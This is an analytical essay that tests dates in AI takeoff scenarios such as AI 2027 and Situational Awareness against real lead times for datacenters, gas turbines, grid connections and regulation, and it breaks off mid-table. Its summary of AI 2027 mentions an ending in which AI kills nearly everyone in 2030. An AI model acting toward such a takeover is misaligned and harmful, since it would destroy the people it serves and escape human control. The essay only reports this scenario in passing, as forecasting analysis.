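# Checking AI takeoff scenarios against physical and institutional lead times

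## Scenarios, lead times and how one checks the other

An AI scenario is a story, with dates, of how artificial intelligence might develop and how companies and governments might respond. It is meant to be plausible, but not necessarily the most likely course of events. Several widely read scenarios describe a takeoff beginning in the late 2020s. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human AI researchers to far exceeding people at nearly everything.

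Most of the argument over these scenarios is about whether AI will become that capable that soon. But the scenarios also require datacenters, power plants, chips, government contracts, security clearances and robot factories. People have built or arranged most of these before, so there is evidence of how long they take. A lead time is the time from the decision to get something until it works at the needed scale. Anyone can compare a date in a scenario with the relevant lead time without first settling how capable the AI will be.

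### Three scenarios

In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI able to do an AI researcher's job is plausible by 2027, that such systems could then make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and that by about 2030 a single computing cluster could draw 100 gigawatts, about the output of 100 large nuclear reactors. The essays are mainly a forecast, but they also give the US government a good deal of advice on security and on staying ahead of China. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, lists them among the proposals for getting through the transition.

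The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) in April 2025. The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its own research, has a superhuman coder by March 2027, and has AI that surpasses people at all tasks by the end of that year. In 2028 both countries set up special zones for new factories, which make a million robots a month by December. The scenario has two endings, one in which the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 and another in which people slow down and stay in control. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that they are not making recommendations, so the scenario is a forecast.

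The title *AI 2027* is a little misleading about what the team forecast. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the year by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, and it can fall after the most likely year. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote much of the text, had given more detail at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the stage at which AI rapidly improves AI, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

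Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team tried to make the main points, such as government involvement, match what they thought most likely. He said they then had to fill in many details they knew were individually improbable.

Both remarks matter for a test of the dates. Calling a date unlikely adds little, because these writers have already said so. Showing that nobody could meet the date is a stronger objection, especially if later events in the scenario depend on it.

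The forecasts have since moved both ways. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would choose it over the world's best human research team working without AI. Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, from which they estimate that AI is already speeding up progress at one leading company 1.7-fold. So the 2027 dates are being taken seriously again, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at only about 65% of the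 scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

The AI Futures Project published the third scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, with Thomas Larsen as first author. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and let many companies advance slowly under mutual inspection, which delays superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would arrive in 2030 without the deal. The group presents the plan as a recommendation and predicts only what would follow if governments adopted it.

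Lead times matter at least as much for a proposal as for a forecast, because a plan whose first step is already overdue cannot be carried out as written, whereas a forecast whose date is too early is wrong only about timing.

### Latest start date and slack

Suppose a power plant takes 30 months from decision to full output, and in some story it must run in December 2027. Counting back 30 months gives June 2025, which is the plant's latest start date:

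latest start date = claimed date − lead time

If nobody had committed to the plant by June 2025, it will not run in December 2027 at that speed, whatever happens in between. The plot supplies the second number needed, the earliest date on which work could have begun. The gap between the two is the slack:

slack = latest start date − earliest possible start

If the company in the story decides to build the plant in January 2025, the slack is five months, so the builders can lose that much time to a strike or a late delivery and still meet the date. If the company decides in January 2026, the slack is minus seven months, and the plant will be seven months late even if nothing delays the work.

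The method can test a forecast well before it comes due, because the latest start date may already have passed. For example, a plant due in December 2027 with a 30-month lead time should be at least 18 months along by December 2026, and people can look for it then.

The same calculation applies to *Plan A*. Its deal depends on technology that lets each country monitor the other's datacenters, which Alexander estimates would take one to two years to get ready (*Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). If inspectors need it at the start of 2029 and it takes two years, developers must begin by the start of 2027. Alexander mentions grants to groups that were already working on it in July 2026, which leaves about six months of slack, or more if the deal comes late in 2029. The estimate covers only development, and installing the equipment in every datacenter would take further time.

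The earliest possible start is often the harder number to determine. A company can order equipment years before it needs it, but a government cannot respond to an event that has not happened yet. In October 2027 of *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House responds by placing officials on a joint committee that oversees OpenBrain. Part of the work on that response could have started before the leak, because the officials expand a contract that the government already had, and some of them were already nervous. Plot details like these can change the slack by months.

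Announced lead times also need care, because they often start at groundbreaking, when the owner may already have the land, the permits and orders placed for equipment that takes a long time to arrive, and they often end when the first section works. As defined above, lead time runs from the decision to go ahead until the whole project operates at the scale the scenario requires, so a building constructed in one year may have a lead time of two years.

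### What money can shorten

A rich and determined owner can cut some delays and not others. To see which, break the plant's 30 months into steps (the figures are invented):

- Permits take 8 months.
- Construction takes 14 months and cannot start without the permits.
- The turbine takes 20 months to arrive, but the owner can order it on the first day, so this wait runs alongside the first two steps.
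- Installation and testing take 8 months and need both the building and the turbine.

The building is ready after 8 + 14 = 22 months, two months after the turbine arrives, and the plant runs after 22 + 8 = 30 months. Permits, construction and installation form the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. The length of this path is the shortest possible total time.

Now suppose the owner pays for night shifts, which cut construction from 14 months to 9. The building is ready after 17 months, but the turbine still arrives after 20, so the plant starts running after 28. Construction is five months shorter, but the plant starts only two months earlier. Spending more on construction would save no more time, because the turbine is now on the critical path. To start the plant sooner, the owner would have to spend the money on getting the turbine earlier, perhaps by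 buying another customer's place in the queue.

Working in parallel therefore helps only until steps that must happen in order become the limit. Official procedures contain many such steps. When an agency turns a law into binding rules, which is called rulemaking, it usually publishes a draft, waits for public comment and then answers the comments, which extra staff cannot do before the comments arrive.

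A government can remove a step altogether. In *AI 2027*, both the United States and China do this in 2028 by waiving red tape in the new factory zones. This can save far more time than money could, but the government has to draft, agree and defend the waiver, and the months this takes are part of the factory's lead time.

### Before and after AI speeds up building

One could reply that advanced AI will make everything faster, including construction. Whether this reply works depends on the date by which the claimed event is supposed to happen.

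Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the AI speed-up in their scenario with an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than they would without it. It is 1.5 in early 2026, about 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March 2027. The multiplier covers only research on algorithms and excludes gains from adding more computers, so a multiplier of 4 does not mean that construction is four times as fast. Lifland and colleagues' real-world estimate of 1.7 for November 2026 also measures the pace of AI progress and does not directly apply to construction.

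In the scenario, AI starts to run physical construction only in 2028, when a superintelligence directs workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Before that, people have to deliver everything with more or less ordinary methods, so past projects are a fair guide to how fast they can go. The same holds for much of what is due a little later. A plant that takes 30 months to build and is due in December 2028 must start by June 2026, so about eighteen months of the work pass before AI begins directing it.

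Precedent is weaker evidence for claims further out. Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extend existing trends in their forecast through 2026. Their scenario then fits the leap from human-level engineering to superhuman ability at everything into 2027, but they find it plausible that this leap could happen up to about five times slower or faster.

Past projects cannot show what a superintelligent manager would achieve, but they can help separate delays caused by bad management from delays caused by materials, machines or law. Kokotajlo and colleagues keep some legal and bureaucratic delays in their own scenario. Military procurement slows the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's AI in late 2026. Even in 2028, with superintelligence at work, new medicines go through the US drug regulator at a speed that is unprecedented but "still excruciatingly slow".

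### Three verdicts

A typical lead time cannot refute a claim by itself. An average includes projects that ran short of money, were held up in court or were nobody's priority, whereas the projects in these scenarios have vast budgets and the attention of heads of state. The US Army built the Pentagon, then the largest office building in the world, in about sixteen months, from September 1941 to January 1943. An estimate based on the usual pace of government offices would have been years too long. The architects were still drawing while the crews built.

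So a test needs two lead times, the typical one and the fastest on record for something comparable. A claim *fits* if builders or officials could meet it at ordinary speed. It is *tight* if they could meet it only at the speed of the fastest precedent. It *breaks* if it calls for more speed than any precedent allows. For the plant due in December 2027, with a typical lead time of 30 months and an invented record of 20, the verdict depends on when the story lets work begin:

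| Earliest possible start | Months available | Slack at typical speed | Slack at record speed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 35 | +5 months | +15 months | Fits |
| January 2026 | 23 | −7 months | +3 months | Tight |
| September 2026 | 15 | −15 months | −5 months | Breaks |

If the project starts in January 2026, a sceptic who cites the average lead time and a believer who cites the record are both right about their numbers, so they can keep disagreeing. Calling the claim tight at least makes clear that, for it to come true, this project would have to go about as well as the best one ever did.

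Much then depends on which projects count as comparable. A small datacenter built in a few months is poor evidence of how long one a hundred times larger would take, because the larger one may need more transformers or electricians than the market can supply. Wartime projects may also be poor evidence, since governments could commandeer materials and labour.

A claim that breaks could still come true, since records do get beaten. But the scenario's writer then has to explain which step would go faster than it ever has, and why. "A superintelligence directs the work" may be a good answer for a badly coordinated building site in 2029, but it comes too late for a substation due in 2027. A claim that fits has passed a fairly low bar, because the check shows only that there is enough time, not that anyone would sign the contract or pass the law.

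## Ten gigawatts of datacenters for one company by the end of 2027

The usual measure of an AI datacenter is the electric power it can draw, in gigawatts (GW). In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 2 GW online in late 2025, a peak of 6 GW in 2026 and about 10 GW in December 2027. The company spreads this capacity over campuses across the United States and connects them with billions of dollars' worth of fibre-optic cables, so that they work almost like one site.

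The December 2027 figures come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's co-authors. Together, the two documents have AI power growing like this, in gigawatts:

| | Late 2025 | 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 2 | 6 | about 10 |
| All AI in the United States | – | 33 | 50 |
| All AI worldwide, scenario text | – | 38 | – |
| All AI worldwide, supplement | 15 | 29 | 60 to 62 |

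### Two figures for the same year

The two worldwide figures for 2026 differ by 9 GW, and the scenario's 33 GW for the United States alone exceeds the supplement's 29 GW for the whole world. Dean gets 29 GW by multiplying the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents he expects to exist by 700 watts each. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The 38 GW appears in a box of key figures with no calculation beside it.

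So the numbers in the story do not all come from one model. A gap of about 30% for a date less than two years after publication gives a rough idea of how much precision to expect, and a fair test should not depend on whether a company has 9 GW or 11. The gap also affects how much capacity has to be built in 2027. Going from 38 GW to 60 requires 22 GW, while going from 29 to 62 requires 33.

Dean estimates how many chips the industry can make, looking separately at three stages of production, then how many the leading company gets and how much power they draw. Some critics nevertheless think the scenario leaves infrastructure out altogether. Future Scouting's newsletter essay *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* accuses the team, in a section headed "The missing physics", of ignoring chip manufacturing, datacenter construction and energy, which is wrong as a description of the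 whole project.

But Dean treats power as something the chips will require. He compares the 50 GW with projected US generating capacity of 1,350 GW and finds that it is only about 3.5% of the total. He does not work out how long the buildings would take to build, so the critic has a point about construction times.

### Counting back from December 2027

An ordinary large datacenter takes one to two years to build, according to *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI. For sites of a gigawatt or more, Epoch AI estimates one to three years and leans towards the low end because owners open such sites one building at a time. Among the large sites in its database, the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers*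 (2026).

These build times exclude the early stages of a project. Epoch AI begins counting when satellite images or permits show that crews are clearing the land. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts a typical build at 18 to 24 months once the developer has its permits. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) warn in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, published by the chip and datacenter research firm SemiAnalysis, that a project can take more than four years from the purchase of the land. By contrast, Elon Musk's xAI aimed to bring its second Memphis datacenter, Colossus 2, to a gigawatt within 12 months, which Quartz (2026) described as the fastest such buildout.

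| Clock starts at | Lead time | Latest start date for December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, fastest gigawatt site (Quartz) | 12 months | December 2026 |
| Permits, typical site (Goldman Sachs) | 18 to 24 months | December 2025 to June 2026 |
| Construction, very large site (Epoch AI) | up to 36 months | December 2024 |
| Land purchase, slow project (Knuhtsen and colleagues) | over 48 months | before December 2023 |

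OpenBrain can order datacenters without waiting for any other event in the plot, and the scenario has construction under way in late 2025. A site that gets its permits in December 2025 has 24 months to open by the end of 2027. It would open zero to six months early at Goldman Sachs' typical speed, and a year late at Epoch AI's slowest estimate for a very large site. The real companies started sooner. The developer Crusoe broke ground on OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, in 2024 and planned to have 1.2 GW there two years later.

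From December 2026, a site where nobody has broken ground can add to the 2027 total only by matching the fastest project, in the first row of the table. Nearly all the capacity that will count must therefore already be under construction and visible from above. Most of the capacity in OpenAI's two largest announcements of the year will come too late. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reported a 3.2 GW site in Georgia in July, and *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from a SoftBank company in August. That campus alone is as large as OpenBrain's total capacity, but OpenAI leased it 16 months before the deadline, and even at xAI's pace only the first gigawatt or so would be running by then.

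### Colossus and the 122 days

People who expect builders to beat these times usually point to xAI's first Memphis datacenter, Colossus. xAI says in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it built Colossus in 122 days in 2024 after hearing that it would take 24 months.

xAI managed that by moving into a former Electrolux factory instead of putting up a building, by supplying power with gas turbines, and by running the project itself and cutting whatever it thought unnecessary. It may have started using the turbines before it had the permits, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

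The first phase of Colossus was also small, at roughly a fiftieth of OpenBrain's 10 GW once cooling and other overhead are included. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 139 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt) of IT power in early September 2024 and reached 278 MW only the following February. IT power is the power that reaches the computers, and total power is 20 to 50% higher.

Putting up a datacenter's shell quickly does not guarantee that the datacenter will be finished quickly. The developer DataOne planned to use prefabricated parts to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The shell went up very fast, but the electrical and cooling work took much longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the 50 MW took ten or eleven months, which they still consider fast for the industry.

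Colossus 2 is the better precedent. Its IT power rose from 239 MW in October 2025 to 946 MW in June 2026, a gain of about 700 MW in eight months, and with overhead the site now draws more than a gigawatt. xAI kept much of its speed at this scale. The first Colossus took four months, and xAI planned on a year for a site with about seven times the power. This is only one company in one city, but expected dates elsewhere have also moved earlier. In its lead-time essay, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, while its newer data puts the site at almost 1.7 GW of IT power in January 2028.

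### What is already standing

Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest single datacenter has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. The sites now under way will increase it more slowly. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.5 GW of IT power in February 2027 and to remain the largest until Hyperion passes it in January 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would follow in May 2028 with 2.3 GW. Including overhead, the largest datacenter at the end of 2027 would draw about 2 GW, and one company would need four or five of that size to reach 10 GW.

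The scenario's power forecast for late 2025 was close. It had 2 GW, and OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of datacenter power for the end of the year, according to ClawdBytes' *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute yet* (2026). But the scenario overestimated computing power per gigawatt. It had 2.5 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's 1.9 GW to about 1.7 million. This matters more for the chip forecast than for the construction dates. Most of OpenAI's total was visible in the site data. The sites where Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a user, some of them shared with Microsoft, add up to about 1.1 GW of IT power at the end of 2025, or 1.4 to 1.7 GW with overhead.

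Anthropic could equally well stand in for OpenBrain. It had significantly less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025 but has added capacity quickly. The New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for it went from 398 MW to 910 MW of IT power between June 2025 and March 2026. With three smaller sites that Epoch AI lists as used only by Anthropic, the total is about 1.6 GW, or roughly 2 GW with overhead. Anthropic also uses part of Colossus 2. In April, Quartz (2026) reported a deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 GW more, starting in 2027. So OpenAI and Anthropic each had around 2 GW in the first half of 2026, with much more on order.

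The outlook for the whole United States is less clear. In its general guide to AI datacenters, Epoch AI estimated that the country would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, about half of the 50 GW in the supplement. At the time, it estimated that US AI datacenters used only about 5 GW.

That estimate now looks low. Epoch AI has since calculated that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW worldwide, twice Dean's figure for that year, although some of those chips may not have been installed yet. Epoch AI also puts the capacity of 99 tracked sites at 20.4 GW, including overhead, and its *AI data centers* estimates that a set of 86 sites had 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. The two sets of sites differ, but together these figures suggest a world total of 40 GW or more.

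### How much of the schedule will slip

In 2026 a dispute broke out over how reliable datacenter schedules were. In April, Bloomberg cited figures from the data provider Sightline Climate that about 12 GW of US capacity was due that year and only about 5 GW of it was under construction. Other outlets soon ran headlines claiming that half of the year's datacenters faced delay or cancellation.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject this. Citing satellite images and filings, they say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They argue that most of the "delayed" projects were only announcements, often with no financing or equipment orders, and that a careful forecaster would never have expected them before 2028. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites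 that other developers build and rent out.

Goldman Sachs analysts were more pessimistic in May. They expected about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, and about 50% over two years. In the past, about 72% of datacenters due within four quarters opened on time.

Goldman Sachs and SemiAnalysis can both be right because they measure different things. Goldman Sachs counts a project that opens late as a miss, while SemiAnalysis had already left the projects most likely to slip out of its forecast. Figures in *Data center construction trends*, from SynMax, a company that sells construction data, also suggest that announced opening dates are often missed. Nearly 600 projects totaling more than 30 GW were once announced for 2026, and about 200 totaling 10 GW now look likely to open that year.

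Still, the complaint about believing press releases does not clearly apply to Goldman Sachs, because its source, Aterio, also uses permits and satellite images. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts and keeps much of the data behind a paywall, so outsiders cannot easily check how accurate the forecasts have been.

If 50 to 60% of a company's scheduled capacity arrives on time, it needs about 7 to 8 GW of scheduled sites to gain 4 GW in 2027. A leading company with land, permits and equipment orders in hand should do better than average, but even well-funded projects slip. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that a New Mexico campus, part of OpenAI's Stargate building programme, would be ready for customers in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029. The campus was going to generate its own electricity with gas turbines, but Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells after the turbines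 ran into trouble over emissions permits. The switch saved no time because the fuel cells need the same gas pipeline, which was already on the critical path. New Mexico's land office had refused the pipeline a route across state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review.

### Verdicts on the figures

The 2 GW in late 2025 *fits*, and OpenAI came within 5% of it.

Reaching 6 GW in 2026 is barely feasible at best. Starting from 1.9 GW, a company would have to add about 4 GW in twelve months, equivalent to building three sites at the pace of Colossus 2 all year. That is about 30% of the 13.6 GW that Goldman Sachs expects the entire country to add in 2026. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's known sites suggest growth that fast, so the real figure will probably be lower. A footnote in the scenario gives a more cautious projection, that construction will "at least double" OpenBrain's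 capacity through 2026. Doubling would bring it to about 4 GW, which is much easier to reach.

The 10 GW in December 2027 is also *tight*, but I would not call it far-fetched.

Going from 1.9 GW to 10 GW in two years requires growth of about 2.3-fold a year. In its lead-time essay, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of computing power, measured in money, was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the company would reach 10 GW in early 2028. But Epoch AI argues that growth will slow, because each tenfold increase in scale adds around a year to lead times. Applied roughly to power, that rule would push the date back to late 2028.

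Two facts make this timeline more plausible. Colossus 2 went up faster than the essay's typical times, and a company can rent datacenters instead of building them. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use capacity rented from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, so a leading company can grow by taking over space that somebody else began building in 2024 or 2025. Anthropic already does this at Colossus 1, which xAI built. Renting does not create any new gigawatts, but it can shorten one company's wait to the time it takes to arrange a contract.

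OpenAI's own construction is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* finds that work is under way at all seven of OpenAI's US sites, with time to finish by 2029, and that two of them could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027. But OpenAI has pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and one of the towns involved has banned future datacenters. In November, Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that the company was considering whether to revise its 2027 expectations after candidates who favour restrictions won in the US elections.

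The higher of the two worldwide figures for 2026, 38 GW, fits the site data, which suggest that the world already has about that much. The supplement's 29 GW was too low.

The 50 GW claim for the United States in December 2027 is the hardest to judge. Growing from the scenario's 33 GW in 2026 would take 17 GW of new AI capacity in one year, twice the 8.5 GW of datacenters of every kind that the country added in 2025. Goldman Sachs expects 36.3 GW of additions in 2027. Its forecast seems to allow for delays already, because the 2.2 GW that opened in early 2026 and the 11.5 GW expected in the rest of that year add up to almost exactly its 2026 total. If the 2027 forecast is right, AI would need about half of the new capacity. That is far more construction than in any previous year, but each project could still take the usual 18 to 24 months, with many more running at once. The claim is therefore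 *tight*, and it depends on sites that crews had started by about the middle of 2026.

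## A 100-gigawatt cluster by 2030

OpenBrain's 10 GW would sit on campuses all over the United States. Aschenbrenner's largest figure is ten times higher and refers to a single cluster. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, one of the essays in *Situational Awareness*, he projects the growth of the largest training clusters to the end of the decade:

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
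|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

Aschenbrenner's projection starts from the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about threefold a year, or tenfold every two years, and he assumes this will continue. He allows one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which covers the chip's own 700 watts plus cooling, networking and storage. A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of US electricity production, and datacenters that serve users would add to that. He forecasts that by 2030 all AI worldwide will use the equivalent of total US electricity production.

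He calls these rough numbers. He also thinks a cluster costing $100 billion or less will probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the mental work people do. So his AGI date could hold even if the 100 GW cluster came years late. The delay would matter more for superintelligence, which he suggests companies might train and run on the trillion-dollar cluster.

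Real clusters have kept up with the scenario so far. Colossus had about 100,000 chips in 2024, and Colossus 2 reached about 1 GW in mid-2026. The next two steps, to 10 GW and then 100 GW, are each a tenfold increase.

### The natural gas argument

Aschenbrenner expects power to be the main limit on supply. The grid has little spare capacity, power is usually committed under long-term contracts, and a large nuclear plant takes a decade to build. He proposes using American natural gas instead.

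The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produce about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. That could run 150 GW of simple generators or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use the gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine. Aschenbrenner estimates that a 100 GW cluster needs about 1,200 new wells. A rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs could drill them in ten months.

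His own figures imply somewhat more drilling. At combined-cycle efficiency, 100 GW burns about 14 billion cubic feet of gas a day, and a new well yields around 10 million, so the cluster needs about 1,440 wells, or 2,400 with simple generators. Forty rigs would take 12 months to drill the wells for combined-cycle plants and 20 months for simple generators, and the Marcellus had 80 rigs as recently as 2019. Drilling could easily finish before 2030 in either case.

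He calls the turbines the harder part. He estimates that 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion and says builders can finish a combined-cycle plant in about two years. He calls the remaining barriers "entirely self-made": climate commitments, permits, utility regulation and environmental review.

Two years covers construction but not the waits for turbines and grid connections, both of which have become long.

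### Turbines and transformers

Developers have to reserve turbines early, because a gas plant can't be finished without one. GE Vernova, one of the three largest makers, had 62 GW of gas equipment on order or reserved in autumn 2025 and 83 GW at the end of that year, according to its results. The total passed 100 GW in the first quarter of 2026 and reached 116 GW in the second (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By the end of September it was 122 GW (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*).

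GE Vernova shipped 5 GW in the third quarter. At that pace it would need about six years to work through the 122 GW. Its delivery dates are consistent with this estimate. In July the company was taking reservations for 2031, and by October it had sold several slots for 2032. A few earlier slots may still be open, but a buyer who wants tens of gigawatts cannot count on them.

According to Ehsan, about 80% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers are traditional buyers such as utilities, and the other 20% are buying for datacenters. If the order book splits the same way, datacenters account for around 24 GW of it.

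*Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are all expanding production, and that the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia is returning to the US market. The rush to order turbines may also be easing. *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026) reports that GE Vernova's order book grew by 16 GW in the second quarter but only 6 GW in the third, and that its chief executive told investors orders had slowed. Demand may be weakening, or fewer buyers may be willing to pay in 2026 for a turbine that arrives in 2032.

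A plant also needs transformers to raise its output to transmission voltage, and the datacenter needs more to lower it again. In recent years, large transformers have commonly taken at least two years to arrive. A developer can order them at the same time as the turbine, so their lead time matters more to a datacenter that buys its power from the grid and has no turbine to wait for.

### Permits, studies and new lines

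While the turbine is on order, the developer can apply for permits. A large gas plant needs an air-pollution permit before construction starts, and federal law gives the permitting agency a year to decide on a complete application. A project that needs federal approval, for example for an interstate pipeline, may also need an environmental review. Epoch AI reports that these reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, and expects them to go faster in the current political climate.

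The developer also has to apply to connect the plant to the grid. As Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) describes, the grid operator studies how the plant would affect the system, decides which lines and substations need upgrading, and assigns the cost. The waiting list for these studies is called the interconnection queue. At the end of 2025 it held 2,061 GW of generation and storage, including 253 GW of gas, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of Berkeley Lab's July 2026 figures.

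In the regions with data, the median project in 2025 waited well over three years for a connection agreement and more than five years to start operating. In 2005 the median time in the queue was 20 months, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association. The median wait fell from 5.5 years for projects completed in 2025 to 4.8 years for those that came online in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

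These medians describe projects that applied around 2021, before the federal regulator reformed the process, and they cover wind, solar and batteries as well as gas. A gas plant that applies today may get connected sooner. But only 13% of the capacity that entered the queue between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025, and 75% had withdrawn. Gas projects finish at much higher rates than the others, but only 18% of the gas capacity in the queue had at least a draft connection agreement at the end of 2025. That is about 46 GW to be shared among all the country's customers, less than half of what the cluster needs.

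After the agreement, the grid company builds the upgrades and the developer builds the plant. The gap between the two medians suggests that this takes about two more years. SemiAnalysis reports that utilities often require developers to post security or sign contracts to pay whether or not they use the power, but that in many cases the utility faces no penalty for delivering late.

### What the regulator has done about datacenters

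Besides power plants, a datacenter that draws from the grid needs its own connection. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, has spent more than a year on the rules for such large loads.

The energy secretary started the process in October 2025 (Orrick, *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies*, 2026). On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules or propose new ones within 60 days. It asked for faster studies, clearer cost rules, provision for datacenters with their own generation, and new kinds of service for customers who can reduce their power use. The orders did not themselves change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026).

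In October FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM wanted to be able to cut power during shortages to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC said this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November the grid operators filed new proposals, and PJM offered to study new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

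After thirteen months, the main reforms were still proposals. If FERC approves PJM's one-year study, it would cut perhaps two years from a typical wait, but the turbines and new lines would still take as long as before.

### Counting back from December 2030

Aschenbrenner writes "~2030", so December 2030 is a generous deadline.

| What the clock measures | Lead time | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|
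| A place at the end of GE Vernova's order book, before installation | about 6 years | December 2024 |
| New plant on the grid, 2025 median (Interconnection.fyi) | 5.5 years | June 2025 |
| New plant on the grid, early 2026 median (Interconnection.fyi) | 4.8 years | February 2026 |
| Very large power plant (Epoch AI) | 2 to 3 years | December 2027 to December 2028 |
| Combined-cycle construction only (Aschenbrenner) | about 2 years | December 2028 |

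The turbine row overstates the wait for buyers who ordered in 2024, when the line was much shorter. The two grid rows are a better guide. When *Situational Awareness* came out in June 2024, developers had 78 months until the deadline, so a plant at the 2025 median speed had 12 months of slack. In December 2026 they have 48 months, and a plant starting then would be 10 months late even at the faster 4.8-year median. A grid-connected plant that joins the queue now will probably miss the 2030 deadline unless it moves considerably faster than usual.

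Plenty of proposed gas plants did join the queue in time, and their capacity had grown to 305 GW by the end of June 2026. The limit is how many of them the industry can finish in the same few years.

Developers planned to add a record 86 GW of generating capacity in 2026, but only 6.3 GW of it was gas, according to OK Energy Today's *U.S. Power Grid to Add Record 86 GW of Capacity in 2026* (2026). Finishing 100 GW of gas plants in the four years to December 2030 would mean adding 25 GW a year for the cluster alone, about four times the gas capacity planned for 2026. The largest gas plant due in 2026, in Orange County, Texas, has a capacity of 1.16 GW, so the cluster would need about 86 plants of that size.

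### Epoch AI's year per tenfold

Epoch AI arrives at a delay in another way, by looking at how much a company spends. In the essay that supplied the 2.2-fold growth rate for the 10 GW test, it lists what a company has to do at each level of investment in computing:

| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
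| Build a datacenter | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
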